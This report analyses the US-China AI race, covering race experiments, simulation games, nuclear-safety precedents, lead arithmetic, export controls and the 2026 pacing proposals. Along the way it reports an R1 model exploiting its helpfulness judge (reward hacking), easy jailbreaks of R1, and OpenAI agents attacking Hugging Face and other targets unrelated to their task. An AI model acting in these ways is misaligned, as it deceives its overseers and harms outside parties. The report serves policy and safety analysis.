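Researchers linked to Anthropic have used Qwen as well. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues studied a Qwen model and a Llama model and found patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattering the user. They could use these patterns to detect training data likely to produce those traits. A leading lab's research therefore benefited directly from a Chinese company's decision to publish its model's weights.

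Two of these studies also used Meta's and Google's open models, so those models could have supported much of this work. Chinese weights made the research easier and gave researchers more models to compare, but they probably weren't essential.

Relying heavily on one family of models can also mislead researchers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train a Qwen maths model with random rewards, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points. The same training did little to improve Llama. A finding about how training changes Qwen's behaviour may therefore not apply to language models in general.

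### Whether a safety technique travelled too

At least one published safety method spread from the United States to China. American researchers developed the practice of training a model with a second model that has learned to judge its answers. DeepSeek used this method on R1, which it released, and trained the second model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. But the method was well known before DeepSeek came close to the frontier, so competition doesn't explain how it reached China. Even with this training, R1 was very easy to jailbreak when run without its filter.

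Distillation can pass on safe behavior as well as reasoning ability. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted R1 to reason through harmful requests and refuse them, then trained its smaller versions on 15,000 of the resulting examples. The small models became safer and kept most of their reasoning ability. This weakens Anthropic's argument that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, reported in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24k fake accounts* (2026). Distilled models will probably lose those safeguards if the developer collects only useful answers, but the developer can also collect refusals.

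It is hard to find a safety technique that went from China to the leading labs and earned the kind of credit that GRPO did. DeepSeek published the instructions for its safety filter, but filters were already common at American companies. The peer review of R1, which Tunstall called "a very welcome precedent", is a better candidate for a practice that others might copy. The reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to add information about safety, though the pressure came from a scientific journal rather than a competitor.

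GRPO saved its users money straight away, which safety methods usually don't. Safety work can also conflict with other goals, as R1's training shows. DeepSeek used its learned judges of helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. When the judges were used for longer, the model learned to exploit the helpfulness judge, earning higher rewards while getting worse at programming.

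## Indirect evidence: laboratory races, simulation games and Cold War nuclear safety

AI companies rarely reveal why they brought a release forward or kept a safety method to themselves. Researchers can still watch people make similar choices in experiments and role-playing games, and study Cold War records of how nuclear powers dealt with the safety of each other's weapons. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't come from people running AI companies, but researchers can use it to test some assumptions of the formal models, such as that people hurry when a rival is close.

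### Rivals who are level and rivals who are behind

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, paid people in Zurich, mostly students, to play competing firms in pairs. In each round, one player could buy a chance of moving up a technological step. Raising that chance from 40% to 80% raised the price from 96 points to 384. A player who was a step ahead earned 200 points a round, while the other earned nothing. Players who were behind got an extra 30 percentage points of chance for free, to reflect that copying is easier than inventing.

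The experimenters varied the strength of competition by changing what the two players earned when they were level. They split the 200 points if there was no competition and earned nothing under full competition, as if a price war had wiped out their profits. Each player chose one investment for starting level and another for starting a step behind, and a computer then picked the starting position at random. Differences in investment between the positions therefore couldn't come from better players getting ahead.

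The table gives the average chance of success that the 86 players bought in the first round, estimated from the reported changes. Long games had a 10% chance of ending after each round, and short games had an 80% chance.

| Position | Game | No competition | Full competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Long | 29% | 39% |
| Level | Short | 22% | 28% |
| One step behind | Long | 29% | 23% |
| One step behind | Short | 25% | 14% |

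Competition made players who were level with their rivals invest more, because staying level was no longer profitable. It made players who were behind invest less, because catching up would only bring them into a price war. They cut back less in long games, where catching up could be a step towards taking the lead.

In a second experiment, 118 people played for 50 rounds. Full competition sped up progress overall, with the leading player in each pair reaching step 13.5 on average, compared with 11.7 without competition. It also left rivals further apart, and the share of time that pairs spent level fell by about 10 percentage points.

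These results fit the close race between American labs better than the race with China. When players in the first experiment were a step apart, only the one behind could invest, so the experiment can't show how a leader reacts to a follower. "Competition" also meant lower profits for firms that were level, not the arrival of a new or stronger rival. Players had no safety choice to make, so investing more harmed no one.

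An older patent-race experiment, by Isaac and Reynolds (1988), did vary the number of rivals. According to a summary by Aghion and colleagues, each contestant invested less as the number of contestants grew, but total investment rose. If AI developers behave the same way, another follower could speed up the field as a whole without making any leading lab work faster.

### A race with a safety choice

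Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, address the question about AI more directly. They recruited people online, paired them as rival companies, and analysed the choices of 338 players. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who went further won 100 units, worth £2.

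A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%, although the researchers had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60%. Players' taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

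The rules help explain why such a large increase in danger made so little difference. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% chance of losing everything, but the player can still expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and sharing the prize. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a player gains most by being slightly less careful than the rival.

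The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would choose it more than doubled, for example from a 50% chance to about 70%. But part of this pattern may arise because some pairs were more reckless than others. The analysis that the researchers planned in advance accounts for this difference. Its estimate is less than half as large as the one in their comparable later analysis, and it narrowly misses statistical significance.

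The claim in the paper's title has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern was slightly reversed. These results are hard to interpret partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders are often players who were willing to take risks from the start.

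Every player in the experiment had a rival, and the rivalry was always equally intense, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. Players' risks also endangered only themselves, whereas an AI disaster could harm every developer and the public. The experiment does suggest that people copy a careless rival, which would matter if a leading lab saw a foreign developer release a dangerous model without safeguards.

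### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing games are less controlled than laboratory experiments but produce a richer story. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising that three of the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, some of which concern safety. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

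Most games had 8 to 12 players, although the five at conferences had 20 to 60. The groups included AI companies, think tanks, insurers and university courses. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In at least ten, people already working in these fields made up more than half of the players.

The facilitators report how often things happened in words, not numbers:

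| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| Technology companies race each other when all research is public | Almost always |
| At least one team champions AI safety | Almost every game |
| Governments race indirectly by backing companies | Most games |
| Governments race each other directly | A large minority |
| The runner-up attacks to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
| Teams agree to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly | A few games, often followed by cheating |
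| A team delays deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

The last row is striking because facilitators explicitly offered teams the choice to delay in almost every game, and many players knew the arguments for caution. Teams playing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their research into capability until near the end of the game. Pausing earlier, before anyone had built the most advanced AI, often led to better outcomes.

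In Gan's model, complete publication removes the reason to race because all labs finish together. The first row seems to conflict with this, but teams in Intelligence Rising can still finish first by using public findings faster or by working in secret.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that teams could enter the last turns with very different levels of safety knowledge. Some lacked the skill or time to adapt published safety research to their own systems. Others kept their safety research private because publishing it might have revealed how to build more capable AI.

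### Why the games can't give probabilities

The rules of a simulation game shape its results, so if agreements failed in nine games out of ten, that wouldn't mean a real agreement has a 10% chance of success. The designers set out to simulate a race, gave teams victory conditions, and made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality. They also built the game so that companies would get ahead of governments that didn't act early. When governments then fell behind, the result partly reflected what the designers already believed.

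The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote up the lessons. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. Players were recruited mainly by word of mouth among people interested in AI risk, and most came from Europe and North America. The facilitators' finding that China took safety at least as seriously as the United States therefore mostly reflects how Western players imagine China.

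Players also have less to lose than real executives. They can't be sacked or sued for cheating on an agreement, and a betrayed rival can't retaliate after the game ends. That probably makes players more reckless at the end of a game than a company would be. On the other hand, they don't have investors demanding revenue.

The games are better at revealing possibilities that a planner had missed, such as an attack by the losing side. They reveal less about fast followers, because startups appear only as outside shocks and the facilitators say they found developers of open models, such as Mistral and Meta, hard to represent. A game with one Chinese company, which usually acts with its government, can't show what happens when several Chinese developers publish competing models.

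### Sharing nuclear safety technology

Nuclear weapons are a real case in which rivals had reason to make each other's technology safer. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why the United States helped some nuclear states make their weapons safer but refused to help others.

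The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons stationed in Europe, where allied forces had physical access to some of them. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about it. The Soviet Union later had its own coded locks, though it is unclear how much the speech contributed.

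McNaughton could share the idea without giving away a military advantage. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate, and Soviet engineers could design one for their own weapons without showing those weapons to anybody. The United States didn't need Soviet cooperation or proof that the Soviet Union had followed its example, because it would have lost nothing if Soviet officials had ignored the speech.

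Later locks were harder to share. Engineers built them deep into the weapon so that a thief couldn't easily bypass them, and fitting one well requires detailed knowledge of the warhead. Ding argues that complex safety technologies depend on practical know-how, which experts pass on by working together. Working together takes trust and increases the risk that one side will learn the other's secrets.

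| Country | What the United States provided | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | A public description of the locks | Detailed designs |
| Russia, 1990s | Secure containers, safer rail cars, and help with guarding and counting nuclear material | Information about its own warheads |
| China, 1990s | Meetings between weapons laboratories on guarding and counting nuclear material | The locks |
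| Pakistan, after 2001 | Training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites | The locks |

Both politics and technology affected cooperation on nuclear safety. Russian and American weapons scientists built working relationships after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Russia badly needed money to protect its stockpile. The exchanges with China stopped at the end of the 1990s, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons secrets.

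The United States faced a legal problem with Pakistan, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help states outside the five recognised nuclear powers make nuclear weapons. Pakistani officers worried that American locks might contain a hidden off switch. Another argument against helping was that a government with better locks might feel safe enough to keep more weapons ready for use. This problem, risk compensation, also appears in the formal models of AI.

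Four American decisions are too few to separate the effects of technology, law and trust. But they do show that hostility alone doesn't prevent a country from helping a rival with nuclear safety, since the United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union within two months of the Cuban missile crisis.

### The missile gap

The American missile build-up that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe also shows that a race can continue after the mistaken estimate behind it has been corrected. In 1960, Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead. By late 1961, satellite photographs and other intelligence had shown that the United States was ahead, but the build-up continued. By then, Congress had approved money and the armed forces had made their plans.

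The correction may also have made the Soviet Union take more risks. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how far ahead the United States was. A year later, Khrushchev was placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Many historians think he did this partly to make up for the Soviet shortage of long-range missiles.

Estimates of China's lag in AI vary widely, so a government could easily make a similar mistake. However, anyone can test a released model within days, while American analysts had to wait for satellites to photograph Soviet missile sites. An error about AI is therefore more likely to concern unreleased models.

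### What carries over to AI

The experiments, the games and the missile gap all suggest that people respond to what they think a rival is doing, sometimes more than to the danger itself. This supports one part of the race claim, that managers notice a competitor and feel pressed to respond. It is much weaker evidence on whether Chinese developers create that pressure, because every player in the experiments and games was in a race from the start.

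In both the games and the nuclear cases, rivals share safety knowledge more easily when it reveals little about how to build something more powerful. AI developers have more trouble separating safety knowledge from capability knowledge, because techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback improve both. The closest equivalents to the early nuclear locks are probably protections against the theft of model weights, reliable ways to shut a model down, and general advice on how to test for dangerous abilities. Sharing detailed tests is riskier, since an attacker may learn what to look for from a good set of questions about biological weapons.

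Ownership also differs, because the American government controlled its nuclear locks and could decide to describe them in a speech, while private companies hold most of the important AI methods. These companies can often publish a safety technique without waiting for a diplomatic agreement, as DeepSeek did with its filter, but they may also keep a technique secret for commercial advantage. A government that wants to offer safety help to a rival might first have to persuade its own companies to share their techniques.

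A nuclear lock also gives a government control over its own weapons, which almost every government wants. Methods for stopping an AI system from escaping or disobeying its developer have a similar appeal, so a follower has a reason to adopt them even if it doesn't care about anyone else's safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests mainly protects other people, and it can annoy paying customers. The history of the locks is therefore a more hopeful precedent for sharing methods of controlling AI than for sharing safeguards against misuse.

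## Arguments about the lead: whether it can be spent on safety

Many Americans who want more caution see their country's lead over China as time that could be used for safety. If the best Chinese models are seven months behind, the average gap up to the end of 2025, American labs could spend seven more months on testing and security before a Chinese rival caught up. This works only if Chinese labs don't catch up faster than expected and American companies and officials are willing to use the time this way.

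### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's case for a longer lead

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

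1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law may forbid such agreements.
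3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

The lead matters most for the second step. Amodei wrote that pacing among democracies would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", because Chinese projects that didn't pace themselves would pull ahead if the democracies slowed by more than that lead. But he thought alignment research needed an extra year or two, which is longer than most estimates of the current lead, so the plan requires either a longer lead or China's cooperation.

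Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, proposes tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which it says could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It predicts that in a close race, companies in both countries would release models with fewer precautions and governments would be reluctant to regulate them. It also argues that the United States can discuss safety with China most productively when it is far ahead. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, but its argument about close races matches the results of several of the formal models.

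Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who studied the sharing of nuclear safety technology, criticised the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He listed seven assumptions he considered unfounded, including that the next two years will decide the competition. Electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies and armies, so Ding expects a short lead in AI models to matter less than Anthropic does. Slow adoption is less reassuring about accidents and misuse, because an escaped AI agent can do damage before economies adapt to AI.

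Ding also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and cites Armstrong and colleagues. The passage he quotes is about adding teams to a race in which each team knows only its own capability. When capabilities are public, the same model supports Anthropic's argument, because the further ahead a leader is, the more precautions it can take without losing the race. However, the model assumes that the leader will use its whole lead for safety, and a real company might prefer to use it for profit.

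### The arithmetic of slowing down

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction v of its normal speed, while an independent rival continues at full speed. The gap shrinks by 1 − v months every month, so the rival draws level after

L / (1 − v) months.

With a seven-month lead and the leader at half speed, that takes 14 months.

| Leader's speed | Months until the rival draws level | Months of normal progress the leader makes meanwhile | Delay gained |
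|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 28 | 21 | 7 months |
| 50% | 14 | 7 | 7 months |
| Stopped | 7 | 0 | 7 months |

The leader can spread the delay over a longer or shorter period, but against an independent rival the delay never totals more than seven months.

A rival that only copies American models can't overtake them. If it reproduces each model seven months later, it continues at full speed for the first seven months of the slowdown, because it is still copying models from before the slowdown began. Then it drops to half speed too. It stays seven months behind throughout, but the capability gap shrinks to what used to be 3.5 months of progress.

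Chinese labs probably fall between these extremes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American labs, and that learning from them closes about half of this gap. Suppose the leader slows to half speed and learning continues to close half the gap. After t months, Chinese labs would be 14 − t/2 months behind without learning from American labs, and 7 − t/4 months behind with it. They would catch up after 28 months, by which time the leader would have gained 14 months of delay.

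On these assumptions, the lead gives twice as much time as it seems to. This result depends heavily on the assumption that copying will keep closing exactly half the gap. A Chinese lab with fewer new American models to copy could move its engineers to original research and catch up sooner. On the other hand, ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured lead to account for unreleased American models.

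ChinaTalk also considers a different policy, in which labs keep developing at full speed but wait longer to release each model. Chinese labs would then have fewer recent models to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or widen. The delay could allow more testing before the public gets a model, but it would do little about Amodei's two main worries, AI that speeds up its own development and agents that escape during testing, because both are dangerous before release.

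### Whether Chinese labs would slow down too

The estimate that copying recovers half the gap comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It calculated that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs. That should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, IFP estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead. 80,000 Hours compares this with giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

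Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft reached a similar figure, estimating that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But few direct measurements support either estimate, and if Chinese labs are better at saving computing power than IFP assumed, copying explains less of their progress. ChinaTalk doubts that they are, since labs with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements.

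Some Chinese executives also think copying limits how far they can get. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report in which Zhang said that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead. According to another report, he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Either way, one of China's richest AI companies is now preparing to advance without distillation, so it might not slow down much if American labs slowed down.

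Labs can also learn from a leader without distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread when researchers change jobs, gossip or work out a method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible can also persuade other labs to fund it. Chinese labs would gain less in all these ways if American labs advanced the frontier more slowly.

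The autumn of 2026 was a rough test of what happens when copying becomes harder. Anthropic said that new defences had reduced the data distillers could collect by 90–99%, and by late November Chinese models had fallen further behind on one index. But the US Commerce Department had also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, American labs had released much stronger models, and nobody has worked out how much each change contributed.

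Some experts compare Chinese labs to a water-skier, who can't overtake the boat. ChinaTalk prefers to compare them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. This seems more accurate, because a cyclist can overtake and Chinese labs have their own researchers and chips.

### The advantage in computing power

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than its few months' lead in AI models. A rival can take away most of the lead in models by copying or stealing, whereas computing power depends on chips, which can't be downloaded.

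In Parrack's version of pacing, labs limit the computing power they use for research but continue to sell and use their models. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the American lab does research only about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally good models, because research speed doesn't rise in proportion to computing power. The American lab could therefore match its rival's speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

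Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for everything else.

Parrack also thinks pacing may not slow a lab much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026. A steadier lab might avoid some of these setbacks and would have time to improve its protection against spies.

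Parrack considers three objections:

- China might pool its computing power while American companies remain divided. Hindustan Times reports that individual American technology giants have more than all their Chinese competitors combined, so pooling alone wouldn't put China ahead of the largest of them.
- Export controls might fail during the slowdown. This is the most serious objection, because the whole argument depends on China remaining short of chips.
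- The United States might slow down too much and lose its lead by accident. If an American lab really could do research 1.9 times as fast, it would make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. But the estimate of 1.9 assumes equally good models, and a rival that was ahead might have better AI doing its research.

Other estimates of the American advantage in computing power range from tenfold to fiftyfold, largely because they count different things.

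| Estimate | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | Parrack | One leading American lab and one Chinese counterpart |
| 9 times | Parrack | AI computing power in the two countries |
| 11 times | Anthropic, citing another study | What the United States would have, compared with China's AI sector, if it tightened restrictions |
| 16 times | IFP | The leading American labs and Chinese labs, including chips the Chinese labs rent abroad |
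| 50 times | 80,000 Hours | AI computing power that each country produces |

The ninefold figure is the most relevant to how much AI each country could use, while the sixteenfold figure is a better guide to who can build the best models. The fiftyfold figure shows how dependent China is on foreign chips. Some of the difference between the ninefold and sixteenfold figures may also come from uncertainty about how many chips Chinese companies smuggle or rent.

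Converting computing power into time is just as uncertain. On IFP's scale, a 16-fold advantage in computing power equals a 13-month lead, so a ninefold advantage equals about ten months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts a tenfold advantage at one to two years and concludes that safety rules cause too little delay to decide the race. That may be true of rules on testing and disclosure, but slowing down by the extra year or two that Amodei wants could use up the whole lead.

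### Export controls

Export controls are meant to extend the lead by slowing Chinese labs. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Amodei also wanted action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

The existing export controls have large gaps. American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fell just below the limits. They smuggle others, but mostly they rent chips in foreign data centres, especially in Malaysia and Singapore.

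Enforcement does have an effect. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. When the United States tightened its rules on rented chips in the autumn of 2026, Z.ai postponed releases, according to Tom's Hardware.

Critics say the controls push China to build an independent chip industry, which would eventually put it beyond American influence. Ding makes this argument and adds that the harm to the United States depends on how soon AI transforms the world. If that happens within two years, Chinese chips will come too late to matter. If it takes ten years or more, the United States may have given up a lasting source of influence for a short delay.

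Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in chips long before the controls. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Events in 2026 partly support Anthropic. In January, the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of its best chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. So China wants its own chips even when it can buy American ones. But earlier restrictions may be one reason, since they showed Beijing that Washington could cut off its supply.

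The controls may also make cooperation harder. Ding points out that chips could help verify an agreement by recording how their owners use them. Verification would be harder if Chinese labs moved to Chinese chips, as DeepSeek is trying to do, because inspectors could no longer rely on American hardware. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* gives this as a reason Washington is reluctant to go further.

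A column in The New Indian Express sees a tension in Amodei's plan for the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It applies Roussel and colleagues' two-country model and argues that a follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. This is a fair reading of the follower's behavior, but in that model a wider gap still makes the world safer when the leader pauses, because a reckless follower is much less likely to win.

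### How long a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, though they wanted stricter export controls to feel more comfortable with pacing AI development. Amodei didn't give a number either, and asked for a lead "as large as possible".

Qian thinks the problem is mainly psychological. When Chinese models are clearly behind, people point to other Chinese strengths, such as electricity, data, talent or the popularity of open-weight models. No lead in models will seem safe as long as one of these strengths can make people fear losing again. China does generate about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into AI. It also trains many researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working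 at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

If Qian is right, Anthropic's strategy could widen the lead without producing more caution. Politicians could reduce this risk by deciding in advance how large a lead would justify slowing down and who would measure it, but none of the proposals described here does so.

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Anthropic. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. They argue that DeepSeek's progress likewise gave the United States more reason to cooperate, because it could no longer be confident of winning. They propose a joint American and Chinese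 AI laboratory, with each country able to monitor the other's best models.

Roussel and colleagues' model partly supports this argument. In the model, a narrower gap makes a joint pause easier but makes the leader less likely to pause alone. Anthropic's case for a long lead is therefore stronger if the goal is an American slowdown without China, while Goldstein and Salib's argument is stronger if the goal is a joint slowdown.

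Goldstein and Salib also claim that extra effort is worth least when two countries are level, because a small advantage has little value. But in a race where a slight lead is enough to win, extra effort is worth most when the countries are level, which is why close races are so dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Goldstein and Salib's proposal also needs inspections good enough to detect secret research.

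The New Indian Express explains why inspections would be hard. The Cold War arms treaties that Amodei takes as a precedent limited missiles, which satellites could count. But a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering customers' questions.

Many American politicians reject both slowing down and cooperating. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and he has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), Leavy sided with Trump. This view makes sense if China would continue at full speed and a small lead would be decisive. The evidence on copying weakens the first assumption, and Ding's history of slow adoption weakens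 the second.

### What governments and companies did

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposal within two days. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks.

China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay as a Cold War script. The state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a response to Chinese competition and said that a safety framework without China was "not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But the newspaper also called for cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone. Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei was asking them to show restraint while trying to cut off their supply of chips.

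Still, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and the White House describe this in nearly identical terms, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither account mentions limits on development.

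The two leaders described their aims differently. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump had said before the visit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had rejected wider cooperation.

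The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke. An incident channel could stop an escaped AI agent from causing a crisis between the two countries, but it doesn't give either a reason to develop AI more slowly.

On 29 September, between the two meetings, Trump and the leaders of six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains its four layers of control:

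| Layer | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Technical controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems |
| Internal oversight | Have a team check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults |
| Outside review | Hire an independent auditor or evaluator |
| Board | Have an independent committee receive the reports and oversee repairs |

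The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The outside reviews resemble Amodei's first step, but the accord doesn't include the limits on progress in his second step.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop the next one, so that people had time to study the new model. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who thought Amodei's proposal was too weak and wanted to ban AI that people can't control.

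Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and their lead over China rarely exceeds six to 12 months.

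Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over another American lab. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. An American competitor is therefore likely to overtake Anthropic well before a Chinese one does, and Anthropic could use its whole lead over China for safety only if a rule or agreement also covered its American competitors.
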